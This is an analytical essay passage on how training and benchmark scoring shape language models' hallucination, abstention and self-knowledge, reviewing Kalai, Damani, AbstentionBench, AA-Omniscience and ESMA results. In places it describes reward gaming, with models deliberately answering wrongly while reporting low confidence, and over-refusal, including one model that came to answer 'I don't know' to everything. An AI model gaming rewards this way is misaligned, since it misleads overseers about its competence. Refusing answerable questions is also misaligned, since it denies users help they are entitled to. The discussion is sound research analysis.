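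A model trained only to predict text already tends to invent facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, its rate of false statements should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen once in a sample estimates how often the next item will be new. A model that imitates the text will still produce dates for people whose birthdays it never saw. Later training could teach it to decline these questions, but not if the scoring rewards guessing.

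*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the argument that appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, compares two of OpenAI's own models on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The models answered them once in the usual way and once with an instruction to guess if unsure:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
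|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, usual prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, usual prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the usual prompt, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When told to guess, as in Hampton's forced tests, GPT-5-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than o4-mini. GPT-5-mini also chose quite well which questions to decline under the usual prompt. Assuming it would get the same questions right in both conditions, it answered 16.0 of the 21.8 percentage points of questions it could get right and 20.8 of the 78.2 it could not. That gives a hit rate of 0.73, a false-alarm rate of 0.27 and a type 2 d-prime of about 1.25.

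OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though declining to answer questions lowered its accuracy, so benchmark scores do not fully determine how developers train their models. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank giving no answer below a right answer but above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues prove that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but they don't measure how much that scoring contributes to guessing in current models.

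### Stating the penalty for an error

They propose fixing this by putting a confidence target in the question. For a target of 75%, the question includes an instruction to answer only if the model is more than 75% confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0.

The penalty follows from the target. For a target t, an error has to lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 0.75/0.25 = 3 here. A model whose chance of being right is p then earns p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 on average by answering. This is above zero only if p is above 0.75. At 80%, answering earns 0.2 points on average, and at 60% it loses 0.6. Targets of 50% and 90% correspond to penalties of 1 and 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, which would make the target 67%. The 2026 version has 3.)

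Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want developers to tell the model about such penalties in the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards, rather than in separate hallucination tests that few people follow.

If the penalty for a wrong answer is hidden, a model has to compromise between caution, which scores best when the penalty is large, and boldness, which scores best when it is small. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess in a quiz and hold back when the stakes are high. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. It needs a graded confidence signal, which the Nagoya task does not, because that task's reward for declining an ordinary test is fixed.

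### What happened when models knew the penalty

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked whether a developer who looked only at scores would adopt a simple check against false answers, in which the model answers a question twice and declines if the two answers are inconsistent. They tested the check on models from four companies in February 2026, again with SimpleQA. Net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.

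| Model | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy with the check | Net score, usual prompt | Net score, penalty stated | Net score, penalty stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Stating the penalty raised every model's net score, and adding the check raised it further. The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but without the check, all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have done better by declining every question.

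The experiment gives only limited support for stating the penalty. The check also improved all four net scores when the prompt did not mention a penalty, so developers would also have had a reason to adopt it under a hidden penalty. Kalai and colleagues report that the check helps when the stated penalty is zero too, but they used a different version there, which picks the better of the two answers and never declines. They did not train any model on questions with stated penalties, and it is still unknown whether such training would make a model more careful when a user states no target.

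### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers also use right-or-wrong scoring directly as a reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard way to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The model earns 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. The researchers kept this reward but also had the model state its confidence, and they added a second term that scores the confidence.

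The second term is a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule that gives the best average score for stating the true probability. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). The full reward is:

reward = result − (q − result)²

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The model earns the most on average by stating 60%. It then earns 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 when it is right and loses 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.6 × 0.84 − 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.36. The average falls to 0.27 if it states 90% and to 0.20 if it claims to be certain.

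The reward also has to encourage the model to give its best answer. When the model states its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², which rises with p, its chance of being right. The Brier term alone would not have this effect, because a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect score of zero, while an honest 60% would average −0.24. Adding the reward for right answers removes this incentive. It would not do so with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, because that score's penalties have no limit. An honest 60% would then average about −0.07, still less than the zero for a deliberate error.

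Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They tested it on new HotpotQA questions and six other question sets. In the table, discrimination is the area under the type 2 ROC curve.

| Reward in training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Other questions: accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
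|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Right answers and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training for right answers alone, the model's stated confidence was useless. Its calibration error was 0.37, which a model that is right 63% of the time would get by always claiming certainty. Adding a Brier term to the reward nearly eliminated this error on HotpotQA and barely changed accuracy. Asking the model trained without that term to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

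Training on maths problems gave similar results. Adding the Brier term cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and barely changed accuracy (72.7% with the term, 72.9% without). But a separate classifier trained to judge the ordinary model's answers was just as well calibrated on maths and better at telling right answers from wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67). Training the model on 500 worked analyses of uncertainty before the reinforcement learning improved calibration further, but reduced accuracy on other kinds of question to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

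The HotpotQA result may also reflect the text supplied with each question rather than memory. Damani and colleagues supplied eight paragraphs with each question and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The model could learn to lower its confidence when the supplied text lacked information, which is a public cue in Hampton's sense. The other six sets include factual questions that do test memory, and the average calibration error across the six sets was still 0.21. On those sets, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

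### Rewarding "I don't know"

Damani and colleagues' reward gives the model no reason to decline, because a guess with 0% confidence loses nothing. The model can always answer and state low confidence when it is unsure. The training therefore shouldn't cause over-refusal, which is declining questions the model could have answered. The problem could return if a program used the stated confidence to decide which answers to withhold. With discrimination of 0.68, any cut-off that removed most of the wrong answers would also remove many right ones.

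A trainer could instead use the scoring from the confidence targets as the reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and a penalty for an error. This rewards abstention directly, but it could also teach a model to refuse everything. The base model in the HotpotQA experiment was right 39.7% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it would earn about −0.21 on average by answering every question, so it could improve its reward by declining them all. With a penalty of 3, even the model that was right 63% of the time would average −0.48 by answering everything.

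The Nagoya group may have avoided the same trap by giving its early generations no choice. A trainer could similarly start with a small penalty and raise it as the model improves. Reporting accuracy with and without the option to decline would show whether a model had learned to recognise its errors or only to answer less often.

### How models behave now

Two large tests from 2025 suggest that models were poor at declining to answer and that more reasoning did not help. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions that included unknown answers, false premises and missing information. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Training models to reason made them worse at it by 24% on average, even in maths and science, where such training usually helps. Training that rewards only right answers would be expected to have this effect,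 but the comparison does not isolate the reward as the cause. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can represent internally that a problem has no solution and still fail to decline it.

The other test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, written with the help of an automated system. Models cannot search the web, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is the score for declining every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

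Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, does not develop the models it ranks, so its figures are independent of the developers. The top score rose quickly, from 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in April 2026 to 44 for GPT-6 Astra by early September. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

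Two of these models reached high scores in different ways. The table gives approximate shares calculated from the published figures, and what each model would score with other penalties if it gave the same answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | 2 |
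| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 59 | 54 | 45 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon is much better at avoiding wrong answers. Fable ranks first on accuracy alone, and Carbon overtakes it once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. Fable's score in the last column reflects its present behaviour and might not be the best it could do, because it might decline more often if the prompt stated a penalty of 3.

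Higher scores therefore don't always mean better self-knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of the original questions right and about 31% wrong, so when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about half the time instead of admitting ignorance. Fable 5.1 did so about 69% of the time. The two models faced different sets of questions, but Fable's much higher score seems to come from greater knowledge rather than more willingness to admit ignorance.

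Artificial Analysis calls this share the hallucination rate. It resembles the type 2 false-alarm rate, except that it also counts declined questions the model could have answered. A low rate does not prove good judgment, because a model that declines everything has a rate of zero. In early September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the revised test, 4%, but it is not among the top three on the net score, so it must get fewer than half of the questions right and decline or only partly answer about half or more. These figures don't show whether it declines questions it could have answered. Finding out would require a forced test, as it did with Hampton's monkeys.

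### Where the comparison with evolved networks breaks down

Declining to answer benefits an evolved network or a language model only if the scoring rewards it. If the Nagoya networks had earned nothing for declining, as language models do on most benchmarks, selection would have favoured networks that took every test.

The Nagoya task has one right answer per trial, but people often ask language models open-ended questions. If a model writes a biography containing 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is about 36%. If a single false claim makes the whole biography an error, a model with a 75% target should refuse to write it. A user would usually prefer a biography that left out or flagged the most doubtful claims. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover such responses,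 or a useful question back to the user.

The program that scored the Nagoya networks also never made a mistake, whereas the language models that grade many benchmarks sometimes accept wrong answers, especially long ones. Suppose a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers. With a stated target of 75%, a model will do best by answering whenever its chance of being right is above about 69%. If the grader accepts wrong answers more often when they include confident detail, training may also reward the model for adding such detail. Jackson and colleagues compared several graders with human grading and chose the one that agreed best, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

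The greatest difference may be that people's preferences are part of the scoring. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if this network scores length and confidence above accuracy, training will push the language model towards detailed inventions. If people prefer a confident error to an honest "I don't know", declining to answer scores lower than a wrong answer, whereas most benchmarks score the two equally. This is an argument about incentives rather than a measurement of how often this happens, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human preferences has reduced some kinds of hallucination. Users also rarely say how sure they want the model to be, so even a model that followed stated targets perfectly would have to estimate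 how much an error would harm the person asking.

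## Can evolutionary search improve a language model's self-knowledge?

Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a language model's stated confidence, as did Bani-Harouni (2026) in *Rewarding Doubt*. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) instead used an evolution strategy in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. Their method, Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment (ESMA), rewards a model for answering a question correctly and for saying accurately, in a separate context, whether it knows the answer. Every model they trained became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. It is less certain that the trained models use their own knowledge to make these judgments, or that the improvement requires evolutionary search.

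### How the search changes the weights

The model receives each question in two separate contexts, once with a direct prompt to answer it and once with a meta prompt to judge whether it knows the answer. In the meta prompt, the model is instructed to return "Yes" if it is sure and "No" otherwise. Because the contexts are separate, it cannot base this judgment on an answer it has already written.

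Training repeats these steps 750 times:

1. The program makes 32 copies of the model and adds different small random numbers to the weights of each copy.
2. Each copy responds to 256 trivia questions in both forms, and the program calculates its average reward.
3. The program standardises the 32 scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. It discards the copies and updates the original model's weights.

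The update formula is:

θ_new = θ + α × (1/N) × Σ F̂ᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights and N is the number of copies. Copy i has the weights θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is that copy's list of random numbers and σ is 0.001. F̂ᵢ is the copy's standardised score, and the learning rate α is 0.0005.

Suppose there are four copies, and the random numbers for one weight are 1.2, −0.5, 0.3 and −1.0. If the copies' rewards are 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8, their standardised scores are 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34. Multiplying each score by its random number and averaging gives 0.83, so the weight rises by about 0.0004. The worst copy contributes nearly as much as the best one, because its low score pushes the weight in the opposite direction from its random number.

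ESMA builds on a method from *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), in which Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned every weight in models with billions of weights, using only 30 copies of the model per step. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 copies or more for networks with at most a few million weights. One explanation, which *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) summarises, is that the reward in fine-tuning curves strongly in only a few directions, so a small random sample can be enough to find an improvement.

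Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that a parent model can keep improving even when every randomly changed copy scores worse than it does. If the parent scores 1.00 and its copies score between 0.90 and 0.96, standardising the copies' scores still gives the least damaged copies positive values. Most random changes in such a large parameter space do harm, but the differences between copies still indicate good directions, and combining those directions improves the parent.

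This search uses less memory than gradient training because it only runs the model and doesn't calculate gradients. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used simpler random changes to make much larger populations practical, and found that training a model from scratch needs populations of that size. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) improves their method and tests it on models with up to 14 billion weights.

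### What the reward encourages

Park and colleagues give one point for a correct answer and one point for an accurate report:

| | Says "Yes" | Says "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

Saying "No" always earns 1, while saying "Yes" earns 2 if the model is right and nothing if it is wrong. The payoffs match those in Hampton's test if the reward for declining is worth half the reward for a correct answer. The model should say "Yes", by the threshold rule, when its chance of being right is above 50%.

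Rewarding only accurate reports would allow the same cheating as using Damani and colleagues' Brier score alone, because a model could get a perfect record by answering every question wrongly and always saying "No". Let p be the model's chance of answering correctly and s its chance of saying "Yes". If the two are independent for a given question, the average reward is ps + (1 − p)(1 − s), which changes at a rate of 2s − 1 as p rises. This rate is negative if s is below one half, so a model that usually says "No" gets a higher reward by answering more questions wrongly, and training could push it to do so.

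When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with a reward only for accurate reports, it learned to respond "I don't know" to every direct question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. With a lower learning rate, its type 2 d-prime (d′) reached 0.65, but its accuracy still fell from 42.9% to 35.7%. When they rewarded only right answers, d′ barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.24. When they rewarded both, d′ reached 0.93 and accuracy was 41.9%.

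The joint reward changes the rate for p from 2s − 1 to 2s, which is never negative. However, the rate is zero when the model always says "No", because a "No" earns 1 whether the answer is right or wrong. The joint reward therefore removes the benefit of deliberately failing but does little to preserve knowledge that the model isn't confident about.

### Results by model

Park and colleagues trained the models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The table shows results on TriviaQA before and after training, with the hit and false-alarm rates calculated from the published figures:

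| Model | Accuracy | Says "Yes" when right | Says "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% → 42% | 58% → 58% | 50% → 23% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% → 51% | 23% → 71% | 15% → 31% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% → 61% | 48% → 81% | 24% → 47% | 0.64 → 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% → 56% | 20% → 69% | 19% → 33% | 0.04 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% → 56% | 17% → 73% | 12% → 39% | 0.20 → 0.89 |

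The trained Qwen2.5 3B said "Yes" to 51.41% of the questions, and 29.78% of those claims were wrong. Its "Yes" was therefore right on 36.1% of all questions and wrong on 15.3%. It got 51.2% of all questions right, so its hit rate is 0.361/0.512, or 0.705. Its false-alarm rate is 0.153/0.488, or 0.314, and its d′ is 0.54 + 0.49, or about 1.02. The same calculation for the untrained model gives a d′ of 0.29.

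After training, four of the five models claimed to know the answer to more of the questions they got wrong. They had been saying "No" too often, even when they knew the answer, and training made them much more likely to say "Yes". Their "Yes" responses still became more reliable. In Qwen2.5 3B, the share of "Yes" responses that went with a wrong answer fell from 54% to 30%.

The trained models all ended up with a similar d′, however low they started. Two larger models, each with 14 billion weights, also finished close together, with d′ rising from 0.21 to 0.88 in Qwen1.5 and from 0.90 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5. On this task, the method seems to bring weak models up to a level that some models reach without it.

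Park and colleagues also tested three commercial models, without training them:

| Model | Accuracy | Says "Yes" when right | Says "Yes" when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |

The trained Qwen2.5 3B has a slightly higher d′ than any of these, but that doesn't show that it has better self-knowledge. The commercial models had no practice with these prompts, and they made errors on fewer and probably harder questions. Grading mistakes also affect their d′ more. If a third of Sonnet's supposed errors were really right answers, and it claimed to know those as often as its other right answers, its d′ would be about 1.35. The same number of grading mistakes would raise the trained 3B model's d′ only to about 1.08. Newer models have superseded all three commercial models,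 so these figures are weak evidence about commercial models in late 2026.

### Better self-knowledge, or better use of what was there?

The 3B model's accuracy rose by more than 15 percentage points. On the test questions, this accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in its joint reward, and more accurate reports account for the rest. Training probably added few new facts, because accuracy rose by similar amounts on other question sets that the model hadn't trained on. Before training, it had also been less accurate than the smaller 1.5B model from the same family. It seems more likely that many of the answers were already stored in the model, but it failed to give them or gave them in a form that the grader rejected.

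Better answers could have raised d′ without improving self-knowledge. Suppose the untrained 3B model knew as much as the trained one and judged its knowledge equally well, but the grader wrongly rejected 15.5% of its responses. Its d′ would then have been about 0.77, compared with the trained model's 1.02. In this extreme case, better answers would explain about a third of the rise from 0.29 to 1.02. The 1.5B model is clearer evidence of improved self-knowledge because its d′ rose while its accuracy fell slightly.

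However, part of the 1.5B model's gain may come from making better use of a signal it already had. Park and colleagues also calculated a graded confidence from the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". Before training, the area under the type 2 ROC curve for this confidence was already 0.67, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.63 if the bell curves fit and have equal spread. The model's actual responses had a d′ of only 0.20. After training, the area was 0.75, equivalent to a d′ of 0.96, close to the 0.93 from its responses. By this estimate, d′ rose by about 0.33 for the underlying signal and by 0.73 for the responses.

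The 3B and 7B models show no such gap, so training seems to have improved their signal itself. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* examines the related idea that models already have a weak signal of uncertainty, which training connects to their confidence reports and decisions to delegate. This idea would fit Ferrando and colleagues' finding that a model can represent whether it knows a name and still report this badly.

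### Does it work on unfamiliar questions?

Park and colleagues first tested the trained models on a format they had not been trained on. They asked only the direct question and told the model to return "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They counted "I don't know" as a "No" and any other response as a "Yes". By their measure, agreement between these choices and the correctness of the answers rose from 60% to 78% in the 3B model.

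This measure is easy to inflate. An "I don't know" also counts as a wrong answer, so if the researchers judged correctness within this format, as their definition suggests, every refusal automatically counts as agreement. A model that refused everything would score 100%. Agreement is then simply the share of right answers plus the share of refusals, which makes it possible to work out the rest:

| Model | Right without the option | Right with the option | Refused | Wrong |
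|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, original | 42.9% | 38.2% | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| 1.5B, trained | 41.9% | 35.5% | 29.1% | 35.4% |
| 3B, original | 35.7% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 40.1% |
| 3B, trained | 51.2% | 40.9% | 37.2% | 21.9% |
| 7B, original | 50.4% | 49.5% | 10.5% | 40.0% |
| 7B, trained | 60.7% | 56.9% | 9.9% | 33.2% |

All three trained models gave fewer wrong answers. When allowed to refuse, the trained 3B model lost about 10 percentage points of right answers, while the original lost only 0.3 points despite refusing almost a quarter of the questions. The 7B models showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Assuming the option to refuse did not otherwise change their answers, the original 3B and 7B models were better than the trained ones at choosing which questions to refuse. That assumption is doubtful for the original 3B model, which may have underperformed on the direct prompt. The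 results are good evidence that the trained models give fewer false answers, but poor evidence that they better judge which questions to refuse.

The transfer to other sets of English questions is more convincing. Without further training, d′ rose on all three sets at all three sizes. On FreebaseQA it rose from 0.30 to 1.12 in the 1.5B model, and on WebQuestions from 0.39 to 0.66. On grade-school science problems it rose only from 0.08 to 0.22 in the smallest model and from 0.19 to 0.53 in the 7B model.

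The gains were smaller in other languages. In the 1.5B model, d′ rose from 0.08 to 0.29 in Chinese, from 0.27 to 0.42 in Korean and from 0.49 to 0.63 in Spanish. The trained model got only 5.9% of the Chinese questions right, and its reports were accurate on 8.4%. It must therefore have claimed to know the answer on at least 91% of the questions it got wrong. A slightly better d′ would be little help to someone who asked questions in Chinese and relied on those claims.

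### The test with invented facts

A trained model could do well on all these tests by relying on cues that any observer could use to judge which questions are hard. Ackerman tried to remove such cues statistically, whereas Park and colleagues did not. They relied partly on FictionalQA, a set of questions about invented events.

They taught Qwen2.5 1.5B half of the question-and-answer pairs, then applied ESMA using only TriviaQA. The model never practised saying whether it knew the invented facts:

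| Stage | d′ | Accurate reports | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.23 | 76.18% | 1.45% |
| After learning the invented facts | 0.20 | 53.92% | 51.64% |
| After ESMA | 0.65 | 48.97% | 51.09% |

Park and colleagues take the rise in d′ from 0.20 to 0.65 as strong evidence that the model consults its internal state. But the share of accurate reports fell, and the last row is hard to reconcile with a useful judgment. A model with 51.09% accuracy that always said "No" would report accurately 48.91% of the time, almost exactly the published 48.97%. With a d′ of 0.65 and a cut-off midway between the two distributions, about 63% of its reports would be accurate.

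The published figures are consistent with each other only if the model said "Yes" to fewer than about one question in a thousand, in which case its d′ would depend on a handful of responses. Otherwise, the table contains an error or its columns come from different sets of questions. Either way, the table isn't strong evidence that the model consults its knowledge.

Even a clear success on this test could come from familiarity. The model had presumably seen the wording of the questions it could answer, so it could output "Yes" whenever the wording was familiar, without any check on whether it had the answer. Comparing models would test more directly for public cues. If the trained 3B model's "Yes" responses predicted another model's right answers as accurately as they predicted its own, they would mostly reflect how hard the questions are.

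### Do a few weights carry the improvement?

Park and colleagues also measured how much each weight had changed, then applied only the largest changes to the original model. The largest 10% raised the 1.5B model's d′ from 0.20 to 0.63. They describe this as roughly 80% of the improvement, but it is 59% of the rise to 0.93 reported elsewhere in their paper. For the 3B and 7B models, the largest 10% accounted for 78% and 83% of the gain. Applying the smallest 60% to the 1.5B model made almost no difference.

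The researchers suggest that a specialised subnetwork for metacognition might exist, but large changes should matter more than small ones even without one. If the changes follow a bell curve, the largest 10% account for 44% of the total squared change, and the largest half account for 93%. The influential changes were also spread fairly evenly across the model. Comparing them with random changes of the same total size would show whether those particular weights are special.

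Much of the change in the weights may be noise. Even if a weight had no effect on the scores, the update formula would move it by about 0.00009 per step in a random direction. Over 750 steps, these moves would typically add up to about 0.0024, more than twice the size of the random changes used to create each copy.

Such drift could damage other abilities. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on arithmetic puzzles with the evolution strategy and with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. They tested the model's existing abilities with HellaSwag. With the evolution strategy, the HellaSwag score fell by about 10% from its best level, and it kept falling after the model had stopped improving at the puzzles. The score stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolution strategy had changed the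 weights about a thousand times as much overall as GRPO had.

Park and colleagues did not run a general test for forgetting, but the results on the science problems are somewhat reassuring. The 1.5B model's accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 73.6%, and the larger models' accuracy rose.

### Could gradient training do the same?

Park and colleagues chose an evolution strategy because, they argue, backpropagation (the usual way to calculate gradients) cannot work across separate contexts. Three of the four researchers work at Cognizant AI Lab, whose account, *Training Metacognition in Language Models with Evolution Strategies* (2026), makes the milder and more defensible claim that assigning gradients is difficult in this case.

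The joint reward does have a gradient. With p and s defined as before, the average reward for one question is p + ps + (1 − p)(1 − s). Its derivative is 2s with respect to p and 2p − 1 with respect to s. If p is 0.8 and s is 0.3, both derivatives are 0.6, so training should make both the right answer and "Yes" more likely.

Reinforcement learning can estimate this gradient without passing any calculation from one context to the other. The program samples an answer and a "Yes" or "No", calculates their joint reward, and makes both responses more likely if that reward is higher than average. The adjustments from the two contexts are added together, as they are for separate examples in a training batch. The estimate may be noisy, because the reward used to adjust each response also depends on the other, but the method is possible in principle.

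The comparisons in the paper's appendices also contradict the stronger claim. All the gradient methods below raised d′ in the 1.5B model:

| Training | d′, 1.5B model | d′, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Supervised learning | 0.40 | not tested |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning) | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| ESMA | 0.93 | 1.02 |

For supervised learning, the researchers checked each direct answer and trained the model to say "Yes" or "No" accordingly. They do not say what reward PPO and GRPO used. If the reward depended only on the "Yes" or "No", the methods being compared differed in their reward as well as their search method. GRPO also improved d′ on all three of the other sets of English questions, and the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning is a viable approach.

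ESMA beat GRPO by more than chance variation among the test questions would explain. In the 1.5B model, the 99% confidence interval for the difference was 0.17 to 0.29. But Park and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, and results could vary considerably between runs. ESMA was also faster, taking under 4 hours on two graphics processors, compared with over 6 for PPO and over 16 for GRPO.

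The strength of a reinforcement-learning baseline depends heavily on how researchers set it up. On the arithmetic puzzles, Qiu and colleagues reported 14.8% accuracy for GRPO and 37.3% for their evolution strategy with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Abdi and colleagues, who used their own GRPO setup and the same evolution strategy, got 56.4% for GRPO and 53.0% for the evolution strategy. They suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation could explain the gap. An independent comparison would be especially useful because Qiu also worked on ESMA, but no other group seems to have replicated ESMA yet.

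One result does favour ESMA. Park and colleagues found that it preserved the model's accuracy on the invented facts it had learned, whereas PPO and GRPO reduced that accuracy almost to zero. Abdi and colleagues found the opposite for older abilities, so which method causes more forgetting probably depends on the task and the settings.

Other training goals are poor substitutes for rewarding accurate reports. When Park and colleagues applied an existing calibration method to the 1.5B model, calibration error fell from 80 to 8 percentage points, but d′ rose only from 0.20 to 0.43. In a related model, a method for teaching refusal greatly improved the measure it targeted, but d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24.

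### Two kinds of evolutionary search

ESMA and the Nagoya experiment both use random variation and a score, but their searches work quite differently:

| | Nagoya genetic algorithm | ESMA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | random networks with no memory | a trained language model |
| What can change | the weights, the number and type of neurons, and the learning rule | the weights only |
| Next generation | varied copies of the winners of local contests | one model, moved by a weighted average of all the random changes |
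| What it judges | whether it still holds a pattern it has just seen | whether it can answer a factual question |
| Source of reward | correct answers and sensible declining | correct answers and accurate reports |

A genetic algorithm can keep several different solutions in its population, whereas an evolution strategy gradually moves a single model in directions that seem to raise the reward. With enough slightly altered copies of the model, the average step points in the direction that raises the copies' average reward fastest. ESMA is therefore closer to gradient training than to the Nagoya search, although it never calculates a gradient through the model.

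ESMA rewards accurate self-reports directly, but its payoffs are similar to the Nagoya task's. They match a decline option worth half a correct answer, compared with 0.3 in the Nagoya task. But ESMA's model answers the direct question even when its self-report is "No", so the program can check every report. A Nagoya network that declines an ordinary test earns the same reward whether or not it remembers.

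The Nagoya search had to produce the memory, the signal and the response to it, whereas ESMA began with models that already knew a great deal and had at least a weak signal of what they knew. ESMA therefore shows that a search can strengthen or use such a signal, but not that it can create one.

Yamato and colleagues traced their network's decision to five connections and the neuron that reads them. Park and colleagues know which weights changed most, but not which internal signals the changed model uses to answer "Yes". To find out, researchers could look for Ferrando and colleagues' known-entity and unknown-entity features before and after ESMA, then suppress them to see whether the improvement disappears.
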